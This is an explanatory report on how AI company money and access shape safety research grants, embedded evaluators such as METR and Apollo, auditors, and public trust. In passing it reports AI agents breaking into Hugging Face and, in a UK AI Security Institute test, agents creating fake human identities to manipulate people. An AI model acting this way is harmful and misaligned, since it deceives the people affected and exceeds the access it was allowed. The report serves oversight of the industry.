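Misuse research suits companies in one respect, because it focuses on malicious users as the main danger and includes little scrutiny of the company's own conduct. None of the second-round titles concerns whether developers keep their safety commitments or report their own test results accurately. Misuse research can still cost companies money. The Forum has published a brief on biosafety thresholds, which are levels of biological ability at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. A test like SecureBio's could show that a funder's model has reached such a threshold,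 so companies have a financial interest in how hard the questions are and how evaluators score the answers.

The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million. The Frontier Model Forum gives the fund's total as $12 million in its annual report and "$10 million+" on its web page *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum plans to spend what remains on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". If the Forum decides which bottlenecks are urgent, the companies' representatives will have more control over the agenda than they had under Meridian.

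### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The Alignment Project started with £15 million on 30 July 2025. Its initial backers included British and Canadian public bodies, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, private investors, and two companies, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud computing business). OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total reached £27 million.

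The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set out a two-stage application process. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem they wanted to solve, 200 words on the budget and links to up to five earlier pieces of work. After eligibility checks, Institute staff called research sponsors assessed whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. A proposal had to meet all five criteria.

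The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 and assigned each team a research sponsor, who spent several weeks helping the team sharpen its aims, methods and budget. The sponsor could also read the final application before the team submitted it.

A panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the full applications and made recommendations, and a Selection Board Panel made the final decisions. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that the Institute kept sponsors off the panel "to avoid advocacy bias". Someone who has worked on a proposal for weeks will naturally want it to win. The Health Effects Institute separates its two committees for much the same reason.

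About one in eight applications passed the first stage, and 60 of the 101 finalists then won grants. The research sponsors had no vote in the final decision, but they made the much larger first cut, based on a short statement and a list of past work. If they shared a preference for certain approaches, it would have affected the programme more than most disagreements on the final panel.

Under the published rules, no company took part in the first stage. The sponsors may still have shared views with company researchers, because the Institute has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. But former employees can also be a company's best-informed critics. The criteria had a more direct link to industry, since applicants were to show that a proposal was actionable by considering how it fitted "industry or regulatory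 needs" for developing AI safely. That is reasonable for research meant to make real systems safer, but it favours work that a developer would be willing to adopt.

| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Meridian Institute, then the Frontier Model Forum | UK AI Security Institute |
| AI companies that paid | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
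| Total | $10 million to $12 million | £27 million (about $36 million) |
| Grants | 12, then 11 | 60 |
| Companies' formal role in selection | Experts on the advisory committee | Each funder could score applications by its own criteria |
| Written promise to critics of the funders | Yes, in the 2024 calls | None in the 2025 guidance |
| Publication | Open release preferred, with reasons for any limits | Limits settled case by case |
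| Main subject | Tests of released models | Theory and mitigations |

### What the rules let a funder do

The Institute's guidance allowed each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria" during the second stage. Final decisions would follow from the reviews. The guidance did not specify how much weight a funder's scores would carry or require funders to publish their criteria.

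The Institute may have written this rule mainly for private investors. The Alignment Project works partly as a coalition of separate funders who share a selection process but have different requirements. Some accept applications from for-profit companies and others don't. Private investors put money into start-ups in exchange for shares, so they have to judge whether a start-up could succeed as a business, which the five common criteria don't cover. As written, though, the rule also allowed an AI company to score proposals that might criticize its methods.

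How much harm a company could do with this power depends on how the funders divide the costs. Suppose the panel approves 60 projects of equal cost, and one company's money covers 12 of them. If the company refuses to pay for five projects because they criticize its work, the other funders can pay for those five while the company pays for five others, and all 60 go ahead. The company can block a project only if the other funders can't move their money, or if its low scores count in the common ranking and push the proposal down to 61st place. The guidance did not rule out either possibility.

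The Institute also left the terms on publication open. It told applicants that it would set any limits case by case, depending on the project and who was paying, and that they should clarify requirements "with the funder before disseminating results". It expected standard grant rules to apply in most cases, with extra conditions where private investors were involved. Some safety research needs limits, since a paper that explains how to defeat a safeguard could help people misuse a model, but applicants could not know before they applied whether a company would have a say over their paper. They also had little room to bargain, because the Institute described the funding agreement as typically not negotiable and paid most grants monthly in arrears, after researchers had reported on their milestones.

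Researchers own what they develop, but the Alignment Project gets a free, worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on to others. The published terms don't limit who can receive it, so an AI company could presumably get a safety method without paying for it. A company couldn't use the licence to suppress research, because it isn't exclusive and the researchers can still publish or license their work elsewhere. Free use by AI developers is arguably the best outcome if the aim is to make AI systems safer.

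The official announcements of the awards do not report whether any company used its powers to score an application, restrict a publication or receive a licence. It may be too early to tell whether any publication was restricted, since the Institute recommended that most projects last six months to two years, and many were probably still under way at the end of 2026. The Institute could answer most of these questions by publishing which funders scored proposals, what criteria they used and whether any decision changed as a result.

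### OpenAI's £5.6 million

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million and almost half of the new money announced in February 2026. The companies' combined share must be larger, but the Institute has not published how much Microsoft, Anthropic or Amazon gave. Amazon also supplies computing, which some projects may find harder to replace than cash.

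OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not "influence the existing process" for selecting projects. According to OpenAI, the grant only allowed the programme to fund more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. Another non-profit, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps to administer it.

The timetable supports this account. Full applications were due on 15 October 2025, and the Institute planned to notify applicants by 19 November, three months before OpenAI's contribution became public in February. But the winners were announced at the same time as the contribution, and nobody has published when OpenAI agreed to pay. OpenAI's statement also covers only its own money. Anthropic and Amazon were already funders when the Institute wrote the rule letting funders apply their own criteria.

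If OpenAI's account is right, its money still changed which research took place. The average grant was about £450,000, so £5.6 million would pay for roughly 12 projects. If the Institute funded proposals in order of rank, those would be the lowest-ranked ones to receive grants. OpenAI would have had no more influence over their subjects than a taxpayer, and some of those researchers would have received nothing without its money. This is the strongest argument for accepting company money after reviewers have ranked the proposals. A donor that contributes at that stage can expand the programme but has little opportunity to steer it, provided it doesn't pick projects from the list.

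### The advisers

The UK AI Security Institute says seven advisers "will guide the direction and research focus" of the programme. One of them, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The Alignment Project's website and the UK government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, both describe him only by his university post. The press release names him as an adviser and announces OpenAI's contribution, so it was an obvious place to mention the connection.

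It looks odd that the list omits this tie to one of the Alignment Project's funders but includes the position of another adviser, Sydney Levine, at Google DeepMind. Google does not fund the project.

Kolter's seat on the board is public knowledge, and nobody has shown that he steered the programme towards OpenAI's interests. The published rules give advisers no part in choosing individual grants. OpenAI also became a funder only after the Institute had set the first round's priorities. The list should still have included the tie, which would have taken one more line, because agenda bias can enter when a programme's direction is set.

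Another adviser has a conflict that doesn't involve company money. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, founded LawZero, a non-profit whose project is one of three that the Institute chose to highlight from the 60. The awards announcement names him as LawZero's founder and the press release lists him as an adviser to the programme, but neither mentions both roles. The Institute had told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest throughout the assessment, and it may well have handled this one properly, but outsiders have no record of what it did.

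### Bias in research that tests no product

Unlike drug trials and AI evaluations, most of the Alignment Project's research doesn't assess a particular product whose manufacturer wants a favourable result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* calls for projects "to develop mitigations" for the risks from AI systems that don't act as people intend, and the winning applicants come from fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

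The Institute's three highlighted projects show the range of work. LawZero is building an AI system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own goals. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI. They study, for instance, whether deliberately making a system forget things could help to control it. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which would help developers predict what kind of model they will get.

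Company money could more easily affect a proof's assumptions than its correctness, which other mathematicians can check. A proof that people can supervise a very capable AI system will depend on assumptions about what the system can hide and how much time the supervisors have. Optimistic assumptions make a reassuring theorem easier to prove. In experimental work on mitigations, the researcher and the company both want the method to succeed. Nobody in this arrangement loses money if a paper overstates how well a safeguard works, whereas a drug company may pay for a trial that exposes a rival's weak product.

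The choice of questions matters more. The Institute built its priorities around two questions: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Both assume that companies will go on building such systems. The Institute also accepts policy research and work on new threats if they fit its priorities. But a researcher who wanted to study whether a company should have released a model, or whether voluntary promises work better than regulation, would have had a harder time showing that the proposal was relevant. The Institute also suggests that applicants look for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit whose chief executive is another of the advisers.

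Some of the research could also help companies commercially. The Stanford project will examine whether a change to a model's design speeds up training and improves performance. A developer would want that result even if it cared nothing about safety. The same could be true of much good safety research, since a more predictable model is also a better product. This suggests why companies might prefer such work to a study of their failures, though it doesn't make the work biased.

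Critics of NSF's partnership with Amazon feared that companies would steer the debate about fairness in this way, and their argument also applies to alignment. Abebe's point about many people taking money from the same source may be stronger here, because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI pay into both funds. A researcher worried about offending them at one fund can't avoid them by applying to the other.

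In its defence, OpenAI argues that outside researchers are most useful when they do what companies don't. It says developers are best placed to study problems that require the most advanced models and huge amounts of computing, while independent teams can pursue theoretical ideas that may not fit any company's plans. It also wants to support research that would still matter if today's methods stop working. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said in the government's press release that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions". The grant to LawZero is good evidence for this view, because LawZero is trying to show that a safer system would have less autonomy, while AI companies are selling ever more autonomous agents.

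The weakness of this defence is that it leaves companies to study their own most advanced models largely by themselves. Outsiders work on long-term questions, while research on whether today's models are safe enough is left mostly to the companies selling them. The AI Safety Fund does pay outsiders to test released models, so the companies can say they support both kinds of research. But that fund is about a third of the size, and the companies' own body now runs it.

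Unlike the regulator that co-funds the Health Effects Institute, the government partner might not push for harder questions. The UK government's stated reasons for the Alignment Project include wider use of AI. In the press release, AI minister Kanishka Narayan called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and presented alignment research as a way to overcome that barrier. The AI Security Institute also depends on AI companies for what it calls "priority access to top models".

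### The second round

In February 2026 the Institute and the government both announced that a second round would open that summer. In March the updated website still said that applications were expected to reopen then. By August it said that the Institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although the Institute expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gave no reason, and nothing published suggests that a company's withdrawal was the cause.

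Researchers on the 60 teams have less reason to please a fund that may never offer another grant, so the cancellation may have made some of them freer to criticize the companies that paid for it. But their projects are short, and staff on temporary contracts will soon need new money. With no second round, some will probably ask the companies for it directly, without a panel or a government in between.

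## Evaluators and auditors who depend on AI companies

Most of the Alignment Project's researchers work on general methods, so a disappointing result need not embarrass any company. Outside evaluators, by contrast, test a particular company's models or check whether it follows its own safety rules, and an unfavourable report can delay a release or alarm investors. Until recently, they often saw a model only shortly before its launch. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators, outside testers who work temporarily inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

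Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, argued for this access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued that a model can do damage inside a company long before its release, and that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But it could cite a recent case in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That problem arose long before the model reached the final version that outsiders usually test.

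An evaluator can depend on a company in several ways, and a rule against fees addresses only one of them. A company that pays a fee can hire somebody else next time. A company that pays nothing may still provide free use of its models, and it can end the access an evaluation requires. Individual evaluators may hope for a job at the company, or have friends and former colleagues there. An evaluator's donors may own shares in the company, so they have more to give when it does well.

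### Who pays METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire

METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, gets nearly all its income from donations. On its website, METR names donors such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute, and mentions a small contract with the European AI Office. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them. Companies measure and bill the use of their models in tokens, which are small pieces of text, so METR is receiving free computing.

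METR has become stricter about its donors. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once said that it accepted donations from AI companies' employees, except senior decision-makers, and kept the total below half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now refuses any donation made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced models).

METR did not depend on Anthropic's money, but it did not have full control over publication. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

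Apollo Research has received company money indirectly, through a grant in the second round of the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI helped to start. The fund had several other donors, so this is a modest conflict of interest. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four outside assessors, including Apollo, METR and the start-up Goodfire. Apollo also offers a monitoring product, Watcher. If it sold Watcher to a company it was evaluating, the conflict of interest could be much larger.

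SecureBio won grants in both rounds of the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic helped start, and now evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the company's criteria for evaluators, who should not hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether two grants from a shared fund amount to financial dependence would depend on how much other income SecureBio has.

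Goodfire is a commercial company that studies how AI models work internally. Anthropic invested in it as part of a $50 million funding round in April 2025. Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of company ties in social media research, points out this connection in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). If Anthropic still holds its stake, one of OpenAI's assessors is partly owned by a close competitor. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but if it does, any resulting bias would probably be against OpenAI.

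### The evaluators' own conditions

Six days after Altman's promise, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators with twelve member organizations, published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum. More than 200 people have signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

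The letter calls for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They must have full editorial control and must disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies may not own them, govern them or do other significant business with them. Evaluators may not accept any payment or reward that depends on their findings.

These terms still allow a company to pay for its own evaluation. Even if the fee is flat, the company might not rehire an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. The signatories therefore also want evaluators to have funding that continues after they reach unflattering conclusions, and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. They don't specify where the funding should come from. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first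 money. No single company could then punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. But company representatives make up the Forum's board, so someone else would have to choose the evaluators to prevent the companies from jointly dropping an unwelcome one.

Under the other conditions, each company should have several evaluators and let them make their disagreements public. The evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees and a direct line to the board. The company may redact their reports only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

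Some of the signatories work for organizations that would do these evaluations, including Transluce, METR and SecureBio, although all of them signed in a personal capacity. They stand to gain if every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators. But the conditions would also restrict them, and the conditions on redaction are stricter than the terms METR had at Anthropic.

| Condition in the letter | METR at Anthropic in 2026 |
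|---|---|
| No ownership or governance by AI companies | Non-profit, funded by donations |
| No reward that depends on the findings | No payment, but free tokens |
| Access like that of highly privileged employees | "Employee-like access", announced in October |
| Redaction only to protect listed interests | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Funding secure after unflattering findings | Funding comes from donors, but Anthropic controls access |

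### Bak-Coleman's criticism

In November, Bak-Coleman argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the Forum's members have too many ties to the industry for the public to accept them as independent. He mapped the connections among AI companies, their billionaire investors, charities and evaluators. In his account, the investors fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among these organizations. Page Hedley, who leads Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser at Transluce.

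Bak-Coleman's argument is mainly about trust, and he doesn't identify an evaluation that these ties biased. He borrows his test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, under which the question is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published every detail of a possible conflict. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell in place of the AI companies. Many people would trust such evaluators less, but that doesn't show whether their reports are wrong.

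Few people can test the most advanced models, and many of them learned how at an AI company or close to one. A ban on anyone with past ties would exclude much of this expertise. Evaluators could instead disclose recent ties and stay out of evaluations of a former employer for a few years after leaving.

People involved with the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, its 19-page standard for independent evaluations. In his second essay, Bak-Coleman argues that the standard is full of loopholes. Its checklist covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the company under test or a direct competitor, but not people who have just left or are about to join, though journals such as *PNAS* ask authors about past ties too. AEF-1 forbids the company under test from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. According to Bak-Coleman, it also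 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

He gives three examples of the employment loophole:

- One of the METR staff who assessed Anthropic in 2026 was in talks with the company about a job, but the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its safety report on the model GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.
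- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist does not mention the earlier job.

The job talks are the most worrying of the three because that evaluator could still gain from pleasing the company. A former employee may feel loyal to the company, but may also have left because of disagreements with it. METR disclosed the job talks in its own report, so readers could learn about them regardless of the checklist. AEF-1's general rule that evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts could also cover all three cases if evaluators interpreted it strictly. But the person stayed on the assessment despite the disclosed conflict, which recusal would have removed.

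Another critic, Gyges (2026), focuses more on personal ties and power in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from judging Anthropic. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. A better disclosure form wouldn't remove this conflict of interest, which affects every evaluator who hopes to return.

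### Donors who own AI shares

Kevin Bass, another critic, made the much stronger accusation in a post on X that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" (Bass, 2026). He based this on his claims that Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, pays for the organizations that fund METR and holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier.

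Bass's figures are unconfirmed, and his conclusion would not follow even if they were right. METR's list of donors doesn't include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy that advises Good Ventures. Some of their money could still reach METR through the pooled funds on the list. But for that money to influence an evaluation, METR's staff would have to expect that a critical report would lower Anthropic's share price, that the fall would shrink a foundation's budget, and that the foundation would then give less to METR's donors. Each step is uncertain, and the effect of any one report would probably be small.

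The evidence is firmer for a tie between METR and another Anthropic investor, Jaan Tallinn. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records $548,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, of which $428,000 was matching money. It lists Tallinn as the source. METR's rule against donations from AI companies' employees doesn't cover investors, although an investor may have far more at stake than a junior employee.

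Rising share prices could greatly affect the whole field. US private foundations must generally give away about 5% of their assets each year. On Bass's figures, growth in the Anthropic holding alone would raise that minimum from about $25 million to $385 million. Donors who became rich from AI could therefore decide which safety groups grow fastest.

Anthropic's stock listing in November 2026 should eventually make it easier for such donors to sell their shares. A foundation that sold its shares could use the profit for grants without depending on the company's future success. If it kept them, a fall in their price would reduce what it could give.

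Most of the donations Epoch AI has disclosed came from a single philanthropy, Coefficient Giving. According to Epoch AI, Coefficient Giving gave it another $22.7 million in October 2026. That is nearly half of everything the philanthropy has given Epoch since 2022. There is no evidence that the money came from AI shares, but Epoch would find it hard to replace.

### What METR published about Anthropic

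METR's reports are better evidence of its independence than its donor list. In May 2026 it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI could automate AI research, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. Three months later, despite this unfavourable review, Anthropic gave METR more access.

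METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This took the equivalent of two and a half people full-time throughout. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

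The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

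METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The numerical difference from Anthropic's assessment was small, but it had a practical consequence. An evaluator that saw only the public report could not have made the same comparison.

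METR's headline estimate is weaker evidence that it was willing to displease Anthropic. METR published it two weeks before the stock listing, when investors might have welcomed news that the company was progressing twice as fast. The estimate also involved much judgement. Different choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR reported these alternatives, but a slight bias in either direction could go unnoticed within such a wide range. Anthropic had less obvious reason to welcome METR's criticism of the wording in the company's risk report. METR has also published a critical review of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents.

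Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, the company wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors. This is a legitimate reason, and faster progress elsewhere might also make AI more dangerous. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

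Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this kind of reliance before the report came out. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Auditors therefore can't check a company against an agreed standard, and other researchers need to see the evidence to develop one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or refute developers' safety claims. Cotra objects that companies rarely make claims clear enough to test this way.

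Letting a second evaluator see the unredacted evidence would help, because the two could then publish whether they agreed without revealing the details. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed the value of repeatable tests. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, so it could benefit if companies followed this advice. Agreement between two evaluators who depended on the same company for access would be less reassuring than agreement between two outsiders with a legal right to the data.

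### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed a two-page accord with President Trump. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of oversight at the companies: internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

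The six companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, to put minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by that same January date. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

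Each company hires and presumably pays its own auditor, so it can choose one it likes. Avani Desai, chief executive of the auditing firm Schellman, wrote in Fortune that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A company could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Customers might then mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system.

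Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties before work starts, follow defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so it could gain if companies had to meet these standards. Another auditor made a similar appeal in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) and argued that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut. Both have a commercial interest in stricter rules, but they describe a real problem. If companies can choose any auditor and any scope, a thorough firm may lose the work to one that asks for less.

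Evaluators have similar interests. Desai praises a new service that combines a traditional security audit with certification from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Dattani, the METR board member, co-founded the company and signed the Forum's letter under its name. If the accord creates demand for certified AI systems, he may benefit as a business owner while METR evaluates some of the accord's signatories.

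OpenAI says its agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and the fourth assessor fulfill its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz considers this plausible and calls the choices good, but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. The accord could lower expectations, because a company can meet its terms without keeping a stronger promise.

### Political pressure on government testers

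A government tester doesn't need company fees, but its budget and leadership depend on politicians. The US tester, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is a small division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

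The centre was already weak. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By August, Congress was asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

White House involvement began before that. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre around April. The same report described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Given the timing, political pressure could explain the silence, but so could the loss of two directors. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but without published reports, outsiders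 have little chance of noticing if it did.

The UK's AI Security Institute has its own reasons for caution, because it relies on AI companies for early access to their models and belongs to a government that wants wider use of AI. It has still published unwelcome results. Drawing on the institute's incident report, Moody (2026) recounts in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests created fake human identities and used them to try to manipulate people. The incident reflected badly on both the models and the institute, whose test had let the agents do this. If the institute put its reputation or its relations with developers first, it had good reason to keep the incident quiet.

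The institute also funds METR, a non-profit. A government that wanted gentler evaluations could therefore pressure METR as well as its own testers, although METR has many other donors.

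## How disclosure of company funding changes trust

METR's conflict-of-interest policy depends on how much a reasonable outsider would trust its work. Several teams have asked real outsiders how much they trust company-funded research, though on drugs, food and economics instead of AI. Most found that people distrust such research. The amount of distrust depends heavily on how researchers ask, and it is only a rough guide to how biased the research is.

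### Doctors reading about drug trials

In the best-known experiment, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues invited 503 American specialists in internal medicine to read summaries of trials of fictitious drugs, and 269 took part. *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* (Darrow, 2012) describes 27 versions of the summaries, one for each combination of three drugs, three levels of rigour and three funding conditions. The summaries named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (the main US public funder of medical research), or did not mention funding. The researchers assigned versions to doctors at random.

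The doctors' odds of being more willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a highly rigorous trial as after a moderately rigorous one (odds ratio 3.07). Company funding lowered those odds, with an odds ratio of 0.68 compared with no funding statement and 0.52 compared with public funding. The drop was similar at every level of rigour, so even highly rigorous trials lost credibility when a company funded them.

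Kesselheim and colleagues worried that doctors gave too much weight to a trial's funder and too little to its rigour. But the doctors' response was defensible, because a summary of one rigorous trial reveals little about why the company chose the comparison drug or which other trials it left unpublished. Readers can therefore learn something from the funder's name that they can't learn from the methods section.

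Two European experiments found much less distrust. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 354 French general practitioners summaries based on 75 real company-funded trials. Adding the funder's name raised the doctors' confidence in the conclusions by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 1.0). Disclosing both the funder and the authors' ties to the company lowered confidence by 0.4 points compared with no disclosure. Neither change was statistically significant.

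In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to rate the credibility of a summary of an invented antipsychotic trial. The average rating was 4.64 out of 10 when the summary declared company funding and 4.76 when it didn't. Yet when asked afterwards, the same psychiatrists strongly agreed that a drug company can influence results (8.0 out of 10 on average). They evidently didn't apply this general belief to the summary in front of them. They did rate the trial 0.81 points less credible when the new drug beat the old one.

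These results conflict with Kesselheim's less than they seem to. The American effect was largest for the version that named a public funder, and neither European team included such a version. Doctors who read about a new drug with no funding statement may assume that its manufacturer paid, in which case disclosure would add no information. The French study was designed to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a modest one.

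### How much distrust is justified

*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) compared many kinds of conflict of interest in one survey of economists and 1,500 US adults. Respondents read short descriptions of research findings and rated how much they believed them. They then learned of a possible conflict and reported how it changed their trust, which fell by 28% on average.

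| What respondents learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The author received a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| The author received a $1 million consulting fee | −44% |
| The data are proprietary | −20% |
| The data are proprietary and the result suits the company that provided them | −27% |
| That company kept a right to review the paper | −52% |
| That company waived its right to review the paper | +12% |

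The exact percentages deserve little weight because respondents chose among seven phrases, and Barrios and colleagues decided that "somewhat" less trust meant 20% and "seriously" less meant 50%. They also told respondents that the survey was about conflicts of interest and asked directly about each one, whereas the French and Dutch teams hid their purpose. A direct question probably produces more distrust than a disclosure in small print. Consistent with this, a study of real editorial choices that Barrios and colleagues cite found that a declared conflict made a medical paper 7% to 16.5% less likely to enter a database of important research for family doctors.

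A fee a hundred times as large lowered trust in the author by only seven more percentage points, while the company's right to review the paper lowered it by 64. If people judge AI evaluations the same way, METR may lose more trust because Anthropic could redact its report than it would have by accepting a modest fee.

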